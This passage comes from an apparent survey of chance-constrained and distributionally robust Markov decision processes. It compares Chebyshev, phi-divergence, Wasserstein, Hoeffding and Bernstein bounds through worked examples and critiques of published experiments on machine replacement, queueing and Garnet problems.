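The factor comes from the one-sided Chebyshev inequality. Let $X$ be the return of a fixed policy, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. For any $t>0$ and $u\ge0$, a return of $m-t$ or less makes $(m-X+u)^2$ at least $(t+u)^2$. The average of $(m-X+u)^2$ is $\sigma^2+u^2$, and a non-negative quantity exceeds a threshold with probability at most its average divided by the threshold. Therefore

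$$\Pr(X\le m-t)\ \le\ \frac{\sigma^2+u^2}{(t+u)^2}.$$

The bound is tightest at $u=\sigma^2/t$, where it equals $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+t^2)$. Setting this equal to $\epsilon$ gives $t=\kappa\sigma$, so the level $m-\kappa\sigma$ is safe for every distribution in the family.

No level above $m-\kappa\sigma$ is safe. A return that equals $m-\sigma\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$ with probability $q$ and $m+\sigma\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$ otherwise has mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If the planner promises slightly more than $m-\kappa\sigma$, the lower value is still below the promise for some $q$ slightly above $\epsilon$, so the return falls short with probability greater than $\epsilon$. For every policy, some reward distribution with the given mean and covariance produces this two-valued return.

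| Epsilon | Normal quantile | Factor for known mean and covariance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1.28 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 1.645 | 4.36 |
| 0.01 | 2.33 | 9.95 |
| 0.001 | 3.09 | 31.6 |
| 0.000001 | 4.75 | 1,000 |

As epsilon approaches zero, the factor grows like $1/\sqrt\epsilon$, while the normal quantile grows only like $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\epsilon)}$. Both grow without bound, so neither planner can guarantee anything at epsilon zero, but the guaranteed value falls much faster when the shape is unknown. A planner who promises $m-1.645\sigma$ on the Gaussian assumption expects to fall short 5% of the time. The inequality shows that this probability can be as high as 27% under another distribution with the same mean and standard deviation.

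Knowing only the mean and covariance of the rewards may hardly change the policy. In the earlier one-state example at epsilon 0.05, a planner who knows the rewards are Gaussian takes the more uncertain first action 13% of the time and guarantees 6.59. A planner who knows only the mean and covariance takes it 8.5% of the time and guarantees 3.92. If the rewards are in fact Gaussian, the second policy guarantees 6.56, only 0.03 less than the first. Most of the drop in the guarantee in this example therefore comes from allowing for other distributions rather than from the change in policy.

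The factor does not depend on the number of uncertain rewards, so it can be smaller than the radius of a confidence ellipsoid when many rewards are uncertain. In the machine-replacement problem with 100 uncertain costs, an ellipsoid that contains the true costs with probability 99% under a Gaussian distribution has radius 11.65. A radius of 9.95 is enough to protect the chosen policy under every distribution with the same mean and covariance.

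### Uncertain means and covariances

Under the worst distribution at epsilon 0.05, the return is slightly above average about 95% of the time and 4.36 standard deviations below average otherwise, much like a rare disaster. Past data may well omit such an event. If a disaster has a 1% probability, 100 independent observations include no disaster 37% of the time, and the estimated covariance is then too small. Knowing the covariance is therefore a substantial assumption when the distribution's shape matters most.

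If the mean is known but the covariance may be anything up to $\delta_0\Sigma$, with $\delta_0\ge1$, Nguyen and colleagues change the factor to $\kappa\sqrt{\delta_0}$. If the mean may also differ from its estimate by up to $\sqrt{\delta_1}$ standard deviations and the covariance may reach $\delta_2\Sigma$, their factor is $\kappa\sqrt{\delta_2}+\sqrt{\delta_1}$.

That last factor is exact if the covariance describes the spread around the true mean, but their definition limits the spread around the estimated mean, so any error in the mean counts toward that limit. With $\delta_1=\delta_2=1$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, their factor is 4, but $1/\sqrt{0.1}$, or about 3.16, is enough by the ordinary Chebyshev inequality. Their guarantee is still valid, but lower than it needs to be.

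### Distributions close to a reference

The planner may instead have a specific distribution in mind and want protection against others close to it. A phi-divergence measures closeness by the ratio of the two densities at each point. Nguyen and colleagues consider four such measures, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with a Gaussian reference distribution. In each case the problem remains a second-order cone program, and the planner applies the Gaussian formula with a smaller epsilon.

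The variation distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the densities, shows why. A radius of $\theta$ lets an opponent move probability $\theta/2$ from returns above the level to returns below it. The planner must therefore choose a level that the Gaussian return falls below with probability at most $\epsilon-\theta/2$. If $\theta=0.01$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, this limit is 0.095.

A fixed radius becomes more severe as epsilon shrinks. When epsilon is 0.001, a variation radius of 0.01 lets the opponent move more probability than epsilon allows, so no finite level can be guaranteed. The same radius under the Kullback–Leibler divergence still permits a guarantee, but the planner has to use an epsilon of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸, which raises the multiplier from 3.09 to 5.5. A planner using a very small epsilon should therefore choose the radius and epsilon together.

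The Wasserstein distance also depends on how far probability moves. It is the smallest possible total of probability moved times distance when turning one distribution into another. Ruan and colleagues prefer it because phi-divergence families may include very extreme distributions and moments are hard to estimate from small samples.

Nguyen and colleagues use a sample of $H$ reward vectors as the reference for their Wasserstein family. Suppose there are 1,000 samples and epsilon is 0.1. To break the planner's promise, an opponent has to push the return of more than 100 samples below $y$. The cheapest way is to start with the samples whose returns are already lowest. Lowering a return by an amount $d$ requires moving that reward vector a distance of $d/\|\mu\|_2$. If $\epsilon H$ is a whole number, the level $y$ is safe when

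$$\frac1H\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{lowest }\epsilon H}\max\big(r_i^\top\mu-y,\ 0\big)\ \ge\ \theta\,\|\mu\|_2 .$$

Which samples are lowest depends on the policy, so the problem needs a binary variable for each sample, much like the problem of choosing which models to drop from a finite list. This makes it a mixed-integer second-order cone program, which lacks the polynomial-time guarantee of the other versions.

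### Rewards that cannot be negative

The families so far all allow arbitrarily bad rewards. For the first action in the one-state example, the factor 4.36 gives a level of −7.44 at epsilon 0.05. If rewards cannot be negative, the level rises to 0. It cannot be higher because a distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 4 can put up to 13.8% of its probability at zero, more than the 5% allowed. For a single action, the restriction changes the level only if $m-\kappa\sigma$ is negative.

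Knowing the distribution only partly makes the computation much harder when there are many rewards. For the families based on means and covariances, Nguyen and colleagues derive a copositive programme. A symmetric matrix $M$ is copositive if $x^\top Mx\ge0$ for every vector $x$ without negative entries, and checking this is hard for large matrices. Solvers therefore use a stricter condition that they can check efficiently, which keeps the guarantee valid but may lower it. The Wasserstein family leads to a biconvex problem, which is convex in each of two groups of variables when the other is fixed, but not in both together. Nguyen and colleagues suggest general nonlinear solvers for it, which have no guarantee on running time.

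### Repair policies under the different families

Nguyen and colleagues tested the families on a machine with ten states, a discount factor of 0.85 and epsilon 0.1. In any single period, running the machine is more profitable than repairing it, but profits in the last state are much more uncertain, especially without a repair. Every policy left the machine alone in the first eight states and repaired it about 90% of the time in state 10. The policies differed only in state 9, where an early repair avoids the risky last state. The multipliers in this table follow from the formulas and the radii that Nguyen and colleagues chose.

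| Family | Multiplier of the standard deviation | Probability of repair in state 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian only | 1.28 | 0% |
| Variation distance, radius 0.01 | 1.31 | 5% |
| Modified chi-squared distance, radius 0.01 | 1.45 | 27% |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence, radius 0.01 | 1.53 | 25% |
| Hellinger distance, radius 0.01 | 1.66 | 28% |
| Known mean, bounded covariance | 2.85 | 64% |
| Known mean and covariance | 3.00 | 64% |
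| Uncertain mean and covariance | 4.00 | 60% |

The Wasserstein family, with radius 0.01 and 1,000 samples, gave a repair probability of 2%. Requiring non-negative rewards changed the probabilities by at most two percentage points. This is unsurprising, since every average profit in the experiment is more than four standard deviations above zero.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that families based on distance give better policies than those based on means and covariances, but their experiment does not support this. All the planners in the table maximise the same mean minus a multiple of the same standard deviation, so the choice of family affects only the multiplier, and a larger radius would have increased it. A radius of 0.01 also means something different for each distance. The "bounded covariance" planner is slightly less cautious than the planner given the exact covariance only because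 the experiment set $\delta_0$ to 0.9, although the definition requires at least 1.

They also did not report the guaranteed levels or test the policies under distributions other than the reference, so the experiment does not show how much the extra repairs cost or when they are worthwhile. Mannor's version of the problem gives some idea of the cost. At epsilon 0.01, the Gaussian planner repairs only in the last state and guarantees a cost of about 138. A planner who knows only the mean and covariance repairs one state early about 64% of the time and can guarantee no better than 168.

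For problems with 1,000 to 10,000 states, the mixed-integer program took about as long to solve as the ordinary second-order cone program, except in the versions with non-negative rewards, which took longer.

### Wasserstein robustness as a smaller epsilon

Ruan and colleagues show that for some Wasserstein families, too, the robust problem is the ordinary percentile problem with a smaller epsilon. The reference distribution has to be elliptical, and the distance has to measure changes in the rewards relative to $\Sigma$, in effect in standard deviations. The other distributions in the family can have any shape.

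For a Gaussian reference, the adjustment is easy to derive. Suppose the planner promises a level $\eta$ standard deviations below the mean, where $\eta$ is larger than the usual $z$. Under the reference, the return falls short with probability $1-\Phi(\eta)$, which is less than epsilon. To raise this probability to epsilon, an opponent has to take the returns between $z$ and $\eta$ standard deviations below the mean and push them down to the promised level. With $\phi$ for the normal density, the cost of doing so is

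$$\eta\,\big(\Phi(\eta)-\Phi(z)\big)-\phi(z)+\phi(\eta).$$

The planner chooses the smallest $\eta$ for which this cost is at least the radius $\theta$, and uses it as the multiplier.

| Radius, in standard deviations | Multiplier at epsilon 0.05 | Equivalent Gaussian epsilon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.645 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 2.15 | 0.016 |
| 0.05 | 3.06 | 0.0011 |
| 0.1 | 4.06 | 0.000024 |

Small radii have large effects because the opponent can shift only the tail of the distribution. Shifting 5% of the distribution by 0.2 standard deviations uses as much of the radius as shifting all of it by 0.01. At a radius of about 0.115, the required factor is already 4.36, the same as when the planner knows only the mean and covariance.

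Since each radius corresponds to one adjusted epsilon, Ruan and colleagues tune only epsilon in their experiments. For the same reason, the robust version offers the planner no new policies. Under the Gaussian percentile, CVaR for Gaussian rewards, the known-covariance family, the phi-divergence families and this Wasserstein family, the planner maximises the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. A planner who doubts the Gaussian assumption can solve that problem for a range of multiples, see where the policy changes, and ask which multiple the doubts justify.

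### Weighing the mean against the percentile

Ruan and colleagues then combine two objectives in what they call the return-risk model. It maximises a weighted average of the worst mean return over one Wasserstein family and the worst epsilon-quantile over another. With weight $\omega$ on the mean, the same radius $\theta$ for both families and epsilon below 0.5, the problem is

$$\max_{\mu\in\mathcal{M}}\ \ \bar r^\top\mu-\omega\,\theta\,\|\mu\|_2-(1-\omega)\,\eta\,\sqrt{\mu^\top\Sigma\,\mu},$$

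where $\eta$ is the adjusted multiplier.

At $\omega=0$ this is the distributionally robust percentile problem. At $\omega=1$ it is a distributionally robust MDP, in which the planner maximises the mean return under the least favourable distribution. If the radius $\theta$ is also zero, this becomes the ordinary MDP with mean rewards. The penalty $\theta\|\mu\|_2$ arises because an opponent can move every reward vector a distance $\theta$ in the direction that hurts the policy most. The penalty is smaller for policies that spread their time over many state-action pairs.

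The problem is again a second-order cone program. For large instances, Ruan and colleagues also propose a method that splits the problem into simple steps. With 40 states and 40 actions, their method took 2.8 seconds, compared with 0.6 seconds for the commercial solver MOSEK. With 160 states and 160 actions, it took 168 seconds, compared with 444 for MOSEK. The values it found were within 0.4% of MOSEK's.

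The experiments compared the return-risk model with four others on randomly generated MDPs and on machine replacement. Each planner received 100 to 500 reward samples, and each test ran 100 times. The scores were the policies' mean return and the 5%, 10% and 15% quantiles of their returns. On the random MDPs, the percentile planner did better than the distributionally robust MDP on the quantiles but worse on the mean. The return-risk model matched or beat both on every measure. A standard robust MDP was too cautious and did poorly in most cases, even on the quantiles.

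The return-risk model had an advantage in this comparison because it includes the percentile planner and the distributionally robust MDP as special cases. Ruan and colleagues chose its parameters by cross-validation, so it could move towards whichever objective worked better. The experiments show that this tuning works with a few hundred samples, but they do not isolate the benefit of allowing for a wrong distribution. That would require comparing the same weighted objective with a positive radius and with a radius of zero.

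### Nested confidence sets for transitions

The results above rely on known transitions. Xu and Mannor's model of nested sets, each with a confidence level, also covers uncertain transitions. It maximises the worst mean return over all distributions consistent with those levels, rather than a quantile. Statistical methods often produce confidence regions at several levels, so planners may already have the information needed to use this model.

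In the Dirichlet(10,10,1) example, the risky action returns $0.25-1.25p$, where $p$ is the probability of the bad outcome. Suppose the planner knows only that $p$ is at most 3.4% with probability at least one half, and at most 13.9% with probability at least 95%. The worst distribution that meets these bounds puts probability 50% on $p=3.4\%$, 45% on $p=13.9\%$ and 5% on $p=100\%$. The mean of $p$ is then 13.0% and the mean return is 0.088, so the planner prefers the safe action, which returns 0.1.

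If the planner also knows that $p$ is at most 20.6% with probability at least 99%, at most 1% of the probability can be at the extreme. The worst mean return rises to 0.128, and the risky action becomes the better choice. Under the full posterior, the mean return is 0.190. A distributionally robust chance constraint at epsilon 0.05 would give 0.076 with or without the extra information, because its level depends only on the smallest set with enough coverage, which here is the 95% set.

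For the general problem, Xu and Mannor show that the planner can solve a standard robust MDP with a single uncertainty set, which takes polynomial time under mild technical conditions. Grand-Clément proves a general version for uncertain transitions. Its two main assumptions are that the transition probabilities of different states are independent and that they are redrawn every period without the planner seeing them. The chance of any sequence of states then depends only on the mean transition probabilities, so the planner needs to consider only the possible means.

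If state $s$ has convex nested sets $C_1\subset\dots\subset C_n$ with confidence levels $\lambda_1<\dots<\lambda_n=1$, and $\lambda_0=0$, the possible means are

$$\bar{\mathcal{P}}_s=\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^n(\lambda_i-\lambda_{i-1})\,P_i:\ P_i\in C_i\Big\}.$$

This applies the calculation from the example to whole vectors of probabilities. The sets $\bar{\mathcal{P}}_s$ are rectangular by state, so if they are also closed, the robust Bellman equation gives an optimal stationary policy. Grand-Clément shows that the result is the same whether the opponent must keep one distribution forever or may change it every period.

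Nested sets make a robust MDP less conservative by shrinking its uncertainty set. In the example, the worst value of $p$ falls from 100% to 13%. Yu and Xu extend the approach from nested sets to a much wider class of families.

This model draws new transitions every period, whereas Delage and Mannor's draws them once. In the earlier survival example, redrawing the survival probability every period lowered the average return, and a robust MDP over the mean transitions gives only that lower average. The difference disappears if the process never revisits a state with uncertain transitions, as in the Dirichlet example. Grand-Clément notes that if it can revisit such states, maximising the average return when the transitions are drawn once is intractable in general, even with a single known distribution over two models.

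## Rewards and transitions random together

Delage and Mannor's chance constraint allows both rewards and transition probabilities to be unknown, but their solution methods handle only one kind of uncertainty at a time. Both can be unknown when, for example, a factory buys a new type of machine and knows neither what repairs will cost nor how often the machine will need them.

With known transitions, Gaussian rewards give a Gaussian return. If the transitions are also random, so are the visit frequencies that multiply the rewards. The return is then a sum of products of random quantities, and the second-order cone program no longer applies.

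Suppose a process pays a fixed but unknown amount every period until it ends. A low survival probability is unfavourable if the payment is 1 but favourable if it is −1. The planner therefore can't tell which transitions are unfavourable without considering the rewards.

Correlation between rewards and transitions also matters, even for the average return. Suppose the payment is 0.5 or 1.5 and the survival probability is 0.8 or 0.9, with each value equally likely. At $\gamma=0.9$, the average return is 4.42 if the two are independent, 4.84 if high payments always come with high survival, and 3.99 if high payments always come with low survival.

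A finite list of complete models handles all of this, but the exact programme becomes slow to solve beyond a few states and actions. The alternative is to compute upper and lower bounds on the optimum, which is easier.

### A problem with several costs

Varagapriya's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes Under Uncertain Running Costs and Transition Probabilities*, studies constrained MDPs, in which the planner minimises one expected cost while keeping others within budgets. Its chance-constrained part covers random costs with known transitions, then random transitions with known costs. In 2025, Varagapriya, Vikas Vikram Singh and Abdel Lisser treated both costs and transitions as random.

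Let $C(\pi,\theta)$ be the main expected discounted cost of policy $\pi$ under parameters $\theta$, and let $D_1,\dots,D_K$ be the other costs, with budgets $b_1,\dots,b_K$. The planner solves

$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{\pi,\,y}\quad & y\\
\text{subject to}\quad &\Pr\big(C(\pi,\theta)\le y\big)\ge 1-\epsilon_0,\\
&\Pr\big(D_k(\pi,\theta)\le b_k\ \text{for every }k\big)\ge 1-\epsilon_1 .
\end{aligned}$$

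The first constraint is the percentile criterion written for costs. The second is a joint chance constraint on all the budgets. If both epsilons are 0.1, as in the experiments, the main cost stays below $y$ and all the budgets are met in at least 80% of the distribution.

With known parameters, this is a linear programme in the occupancy measure, and some stationary policy is optimal, though it may have to randomise. When both costs and transitions are random, Varagapriya, Singh and Lisser restrict the search to stationary policies. They leave open when a stationary policy is still optimal among all policies.

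### Mean transitions plus a perturbation

The transition matrix under a policy is $P_\pi=\bar P_\pi+Z_\pi$, where $\bar P_\pi$ is the known mean and $Z_\pi$ is a random perturbation with mean zero. Each row of $Z_\pi$ sums to zero, and the perturbed probabilities must not be negative. The planner also needs lower and upper bounds on every perturbation and every cost.

Let $v$ be the vector of expected discounted costs from each state, and $c$ the vector of costs per period. Then $v=c+\gamma\bar P_\pi v+\gamma Z_\pi v$, and moving the middle term to the left gives

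$$v=(I-\gamma\bar P_\pi)^{-1}\big(c+\gamma Z_\pi v\big).$$

This equation is exact, but $v$ appears on both sides. Delage and Mannor's approximation in effect substitutes the equation into itself and drops the higher-order terms. Varagapriya, Singh and Lisser instead replace the $v$ on the right with limits $v^l\le v\le v^u$ that hold under every possible model. With $c^u$ for the highest possible costs and $Z^l$ for the lowest possible perturbations, which are never positive,

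$$v\le(I-\gamma\bar P_\pi)^{-1}\big(c^u+\gamma(Z_\pi-Z^l)v^u+\gamma Z^l v^l\big).$$

The right side is linear in the random perturbation, and the remaining inverse contains only mean transitions. The flow constraints are fixed again, so the planner can optimise over occupancy measures almost as if only the costs were random.

This bound fixes each cost at its upper limit, so epsilon covers only unlikely transitions. Costs and transitions may depend on each other in any way, but the bound is conservative because it assumes that every cost takes its worst value at once, as in a rectangular uncertainty set.

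For the lower bound on the optimal level, the planner reverses the limits and then uses a simple argument about averages. If a cost exceeds $y$ with probability at most $\epsilon$, and can never exceed $c_{\max}$, its mean $m$ satisfies $m-y\le\epsilon\,(c_{\max}-y)$. Therefore

$$y\ \ge\ \frac{m-\epsilon\,c_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}.$$

Applying this condition to the main cost and the budgets gives a linear programme whose optimum is a lower bound on the true optimum. Solving the upper-bound problem gives an upper bound and a policy. If the two bounds are 100 and 110, that policy guarantees a cost of at most 110, and no stationary policy can guarantee less than 100.

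A one-machine example shows how loose the bounds can be. The machine's cost per period until it breaks down is uniform between 0.9 and 1.1, and its probability of surviving each period is uniform between 0.75 and 0.85. The two quantities are independent, and $\gamma=0.9$.

| Quantity at epsilon 0.1 | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Lower bound | 2.86 |
| True guaranteed level | 4.16 |
| Worst case over all parameters | 4.68 |
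| Upper bound, known mean and variance | 5.54 |

The upper bound is higher than the worst case, even though the calculation uses the tightest possible $v^l$ and $v^u$. A planner with so few uncertain parameters would do better to solve the robust problem. The method is meant for large problems, where many independent errors partly cancel.

### Safety factors

To turn a linear chance constraint into a deterministic one, the planner adds a safety margin to the mean cost. The margin depends on what the planner knows. If the planner knows only the mean and covariance, the margin is the standard deviation times the multiplier Nguyen and colleagues use, which is 4.36 at epsilon 0.05. The Hoeffding and sub-Gaussian inequalities often give smaller margins, but both require the random terms to be independent.

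Hoeffding's inequality uses the range of each term, the distance between its lower and upper limits. The multiplier is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\ln(1/\epsilon)},$$

or 1.22 at epsilon 0.05. It applies to the square root of the sum of the squared ranges, each multiplied by the square of the term's weight.

The sub-Gaussian version applies to variables whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. Precisely, $X$ with mean $m$ is sub-Gaussian with parameter $\sigma$ if $\mathbb{E}\,e^{t(X-m)}\le e^{\sigma^2t^2/2}$ for every $t$. The multiplier is

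$$\sqrt{2\ln(1/\epsilon)},$$

or 2.45 at epsilon 0.05, and it applies to the parameters $\sigma$ instead of the ranges. It is twice the Hoeffding multiplier, but this does not make the margin larger, because a bounded variable's $\sigma$ is at most half its range. At exactly half, the two margins are equal.

Suppose a policy's cost is the average of 100 independent costs, each uniform between 8 and 12. At epsilon 0.05, the versions guarantee the following levels.

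| Planner's information | Multiplier | Applied to | Guaranteed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits only (worst case) | – | – | 12.00 |
| Mean and covariance | 4.36 | standard deviation | 10.50 |
| Mean and range, independent | 1.22 | range | 10.49 |
| Mean and sub-Gaussian parameter, independent | 2.45 | sub-Gaussian parameter | 10.28 |
| Full distribution (nearly Gaussian average) | 1.645 | standard deviation | 10.19 |

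The exponential inequalities have a much greater advantage at smaller epsilons. When epsilon is one in a million, the sub-Gaussian multiplier is 5.26, compared with 1,000 when only the mean and covariance are known. Varagapriya, Singh and Lisser use the sub-Gaussian version only when the transitions are known. When rewards and transitions are both random, they give three upper bounds, based on the one-sided Chebyshev, Hoeffding and Bernstein inequalities.

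The Bernstein version also needs means, limits and independence, but accounts for where the mean lies within the range. For any $h>0$, the probability that a cost $X$ exceeds $y$ is at most $\mathbb{E}\,e^{h(X-y)}$. Among variables with a given mean and limits, this expectation is largest when all the probability is at the two limits. The planner therefore uses that two-point distribution for every term and requires the resulting bound to be at most epsilon.

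This helps most with costs that are usually low and occasionally high. If each of the 100 costs has mean 10 but lies between 9.8 and 13.8, the range is still 4, so Hoeffding's inequality still gives 10.49. The Bernstein version gives 10.25 with the best choice of $h$, about 21, and 10.34 with $h=10$, the value that Varagapriya, Singh and Lisser fixed in their experiments. Every positive $h$ gives a valid bound, so a planner can try several and keep the lowest.

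### Linking the budgets with a copula

With several budgets, the planner must convert the joint probability into a requirement for each one. The safest way is to divide $\epsilon_1$ equally among them, which works however the costs depend on each other. The Bernstein version uses this equal split when costs and transitions are both random. With 15 budgets and $\epsilon_1=0.1$, each budget must hold with probability 99.33%. This raises the Chebyshev multiplier from 3 to 12.2, while the Hoeffding multiplier rises only from 1.07 to 1.58.

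For random costs with known transitions, Varagapriya, Singh and Lisser use a copula instead. A copula is a function that combines the separate distributions of several variables into their joint distribution. If budget $k$ holds with probability $u_k$, the Gumbel–Hougaard copula gives the probability that all of them hold as

$$\exp\Big\{-\Big[\sum_{k=1}^K(-\ln u_k)^{\vartheta}\Big]^{1/\vartheta}\Big\},\qquad \vartheta\ge1 .$$

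At $\vartheta=1$ the costs are independent and the formula is the product of the $u_k$. With a larger $\vartheta$, high costs tend to occur together, so several budgets are exceeded under the same models, and each budget can hold with a lower probability for the same joint probability. The table shows the probability required of each budget for all of them to hold together with probability 90%, if the requirement is the same for each.

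| $\vartheta$ | 2 budgets | 15 budgets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.9% | 99.3% |
| 2 | 92.8% | 97.3% |
| 10 | 90.6% | 92.3% |
| 50 | 90.1% | 90.5% |

Overestimating the dependence is dangerous because the budgets may hold less often than planned. A planner with two budgets who assumes $\vartheta=10$ may let each be exceeded 9.4% of the time. If the costs are independent, both budgets hold only 82% of the time.

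A fixed $\vartheta$ also means the dependence is the same under every policy. But in an MDP the policy determines how much each uncertain cost contributes, so changing the policy can change the dependence. According to *Convexity of chance constraints for elliptical and skewed distributions with copula structures* (2025), most work on the convexity of these chance constraints assumes a copula that does not depend on the decision, and only a few papers allow the copula to vary with it.

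### Queueing control with random costs

The first experiment has random costs but known transitions. A controller manages a queue by choosing one of three service speeds and one of three admission rates in each state. The main cost is for holding customers in the queue, and the controller also has budgets for service and for turning customers away. The discount factor is 0.9, the queue has up to 2,000 states, and each setting has 50 random instances.

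The budgets restrict the controller only because the costs are uncertain. If every cost equalled its mean, the fastest service would cost 10.83 per period, within its budget of 11.30, and turning everyone away would cost 10, within its budget of 11.35.

The Hoeffding version found a feasible policy in at most 3 of the 50 instances at each setting, while the Chebyshev version always found one. Varagapriya, Singh and Lisser attribute the failures to the upper and lower cost limits, which they set at the highest and lowest of 3,000 Gaussian draws. This range is typically about seven standard deviations wide, so at epsilon 0.1 the Hoeffding margin for a single cost is about 7.6 standard deviations, compared with 3 for Chebyshev.

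Among the versions that do not require a fully known distribution, Bernstein gave the smallest gap between the upper and lower bounds but was also the slowest. It took up to 47 seconds, while the fastest Chebyshev run took one second. Computing the lower bound took 0.7 to 15 seconds. Knowing that the costs were Gaussian narrowed the gap further, as the smaller multiplier would suggest.

### Garnets with random costs and transitions

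Only the second experiment makes the transition probabilities random as well as the rewards. It uses Garnets, a standard family of randomly generated MDPs, with 250 states, 15 actions, 125 possible next states for each state-action pair, and 15 budgets. A parameter $\eta$ controls the size of the perturbations. If a next state has mean probability $m$, its probability can rise by up to about $\eta(1-m)$ or fall by up to about $\eta m$.

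The gap between the bounds grew with $\eta$ and with the discount factor, and Bernstein again gave the smallest gap. At the higher values, the upper-bound problems had no feasible solution in some of the 50 instances. The original problems may still have been feasible in those instances, because the upper-bound problems have stricter constraints. The average gaps include only the instances that each version could solve, and are reported only where it solved at least 15, so they probably understate the difficulty at high $\eta$.

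Bernstein took up to 65 seconds, the fastest Hoeffding run took 4.7 seconds, and the lower bound took at most 2.5 seconds. These problems are much larger than the 16-state disaster-relief instances that Meraklı and Küçükyavuz could not always solve in an hour, but the times are not directly comparable because their programme searches for the exact optimum.

The Bernstein version probably succeeds partly because the perturbations are asymmetric. With 125 possible next states, most mean probabilities are below 1%, so each can rise much further than it can fall. Hoeffding's inequality does not account for this asymmetry.

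Both versions also overstate how much the transition probabilities can change. For each state-action pair, they add up the effects of all the upper limits as if every next state could gain probability at once. At $\eta=0.01$ these gains sum to about 1.24. But the perturbations must sum to zero and the possible losses total only 0.01, so the total gain cannot exceed 0.01. The planner could solve a small linear programme for each state-action pair beforehand to find the largest effect consistent with this restriction, which should tighten the bounds considerably.

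The experiment is a milder test of the treatment of costs. The main costs average between 50 and 70 per period, with standard deviations of at most 0.63, so setting them to their upper limits usually adds less than 5%. The bound would be much weaker for a factory whose repair costs might be twice the estimate.

### Which work came first

In 2019, Meraklı and Küçükyavuz treated random costs and random transitions together in MDPs. Their abstract names both kinds of uncertainty, and they contrast their "simultaneous" treatment with Delage and Mannor's separate one. They allow any finite joint distribution, including one in which costs and transitions depend on each other. In their disaster-relief application, uncertainty in the demand, supply and shelf life of relief items makes both the costs and the transition probabilities uncertain. Varagapriya, Singh and Lisser later described their own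 work as the first, to their knowledge, to treat random costs and transitions together in MDPs or constrained MDPs, which is incorrect for ordinary MDPs.

The claim may still hold for constrained MDPs, since Meraklı and Küçükyavuz's problem has no budgets for other costs. The 2025 work also adds convex bounds that need only means, limits and, in the Chebyshev version, covariances, whereas the finite-model programme needs a list of complete models. However, these bounds are not exact, and two of the three upper bounds do not allow the transitions of different state-action pairs to depend on each other.

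Not all research published in 2026 under the name "chance-constrained MDP" continues this line. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) constrains the cost that a run actually accumulates, and distinguishes this from constraints on uncertain cost or reward parameters. Lu and Yi also constrain accumulated costs, and they set a separate permitted probability of failure for each cost instead of one for all the budgets together.

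Varagapriya, Singh and Lisser suggest extending their bounds to allow for errors in the means, variances and limits, which the bounds currently treat as exact. When transitions are estimated, the mean matrix $\bar P_\pi$ is the most important of these because it determines the flow constraints. Until such an extension exists, a planner can run the usual check on fresh posterior draws, counting how often the policy breaks a budget as well as how often it fails to keep the main cost below $y$.
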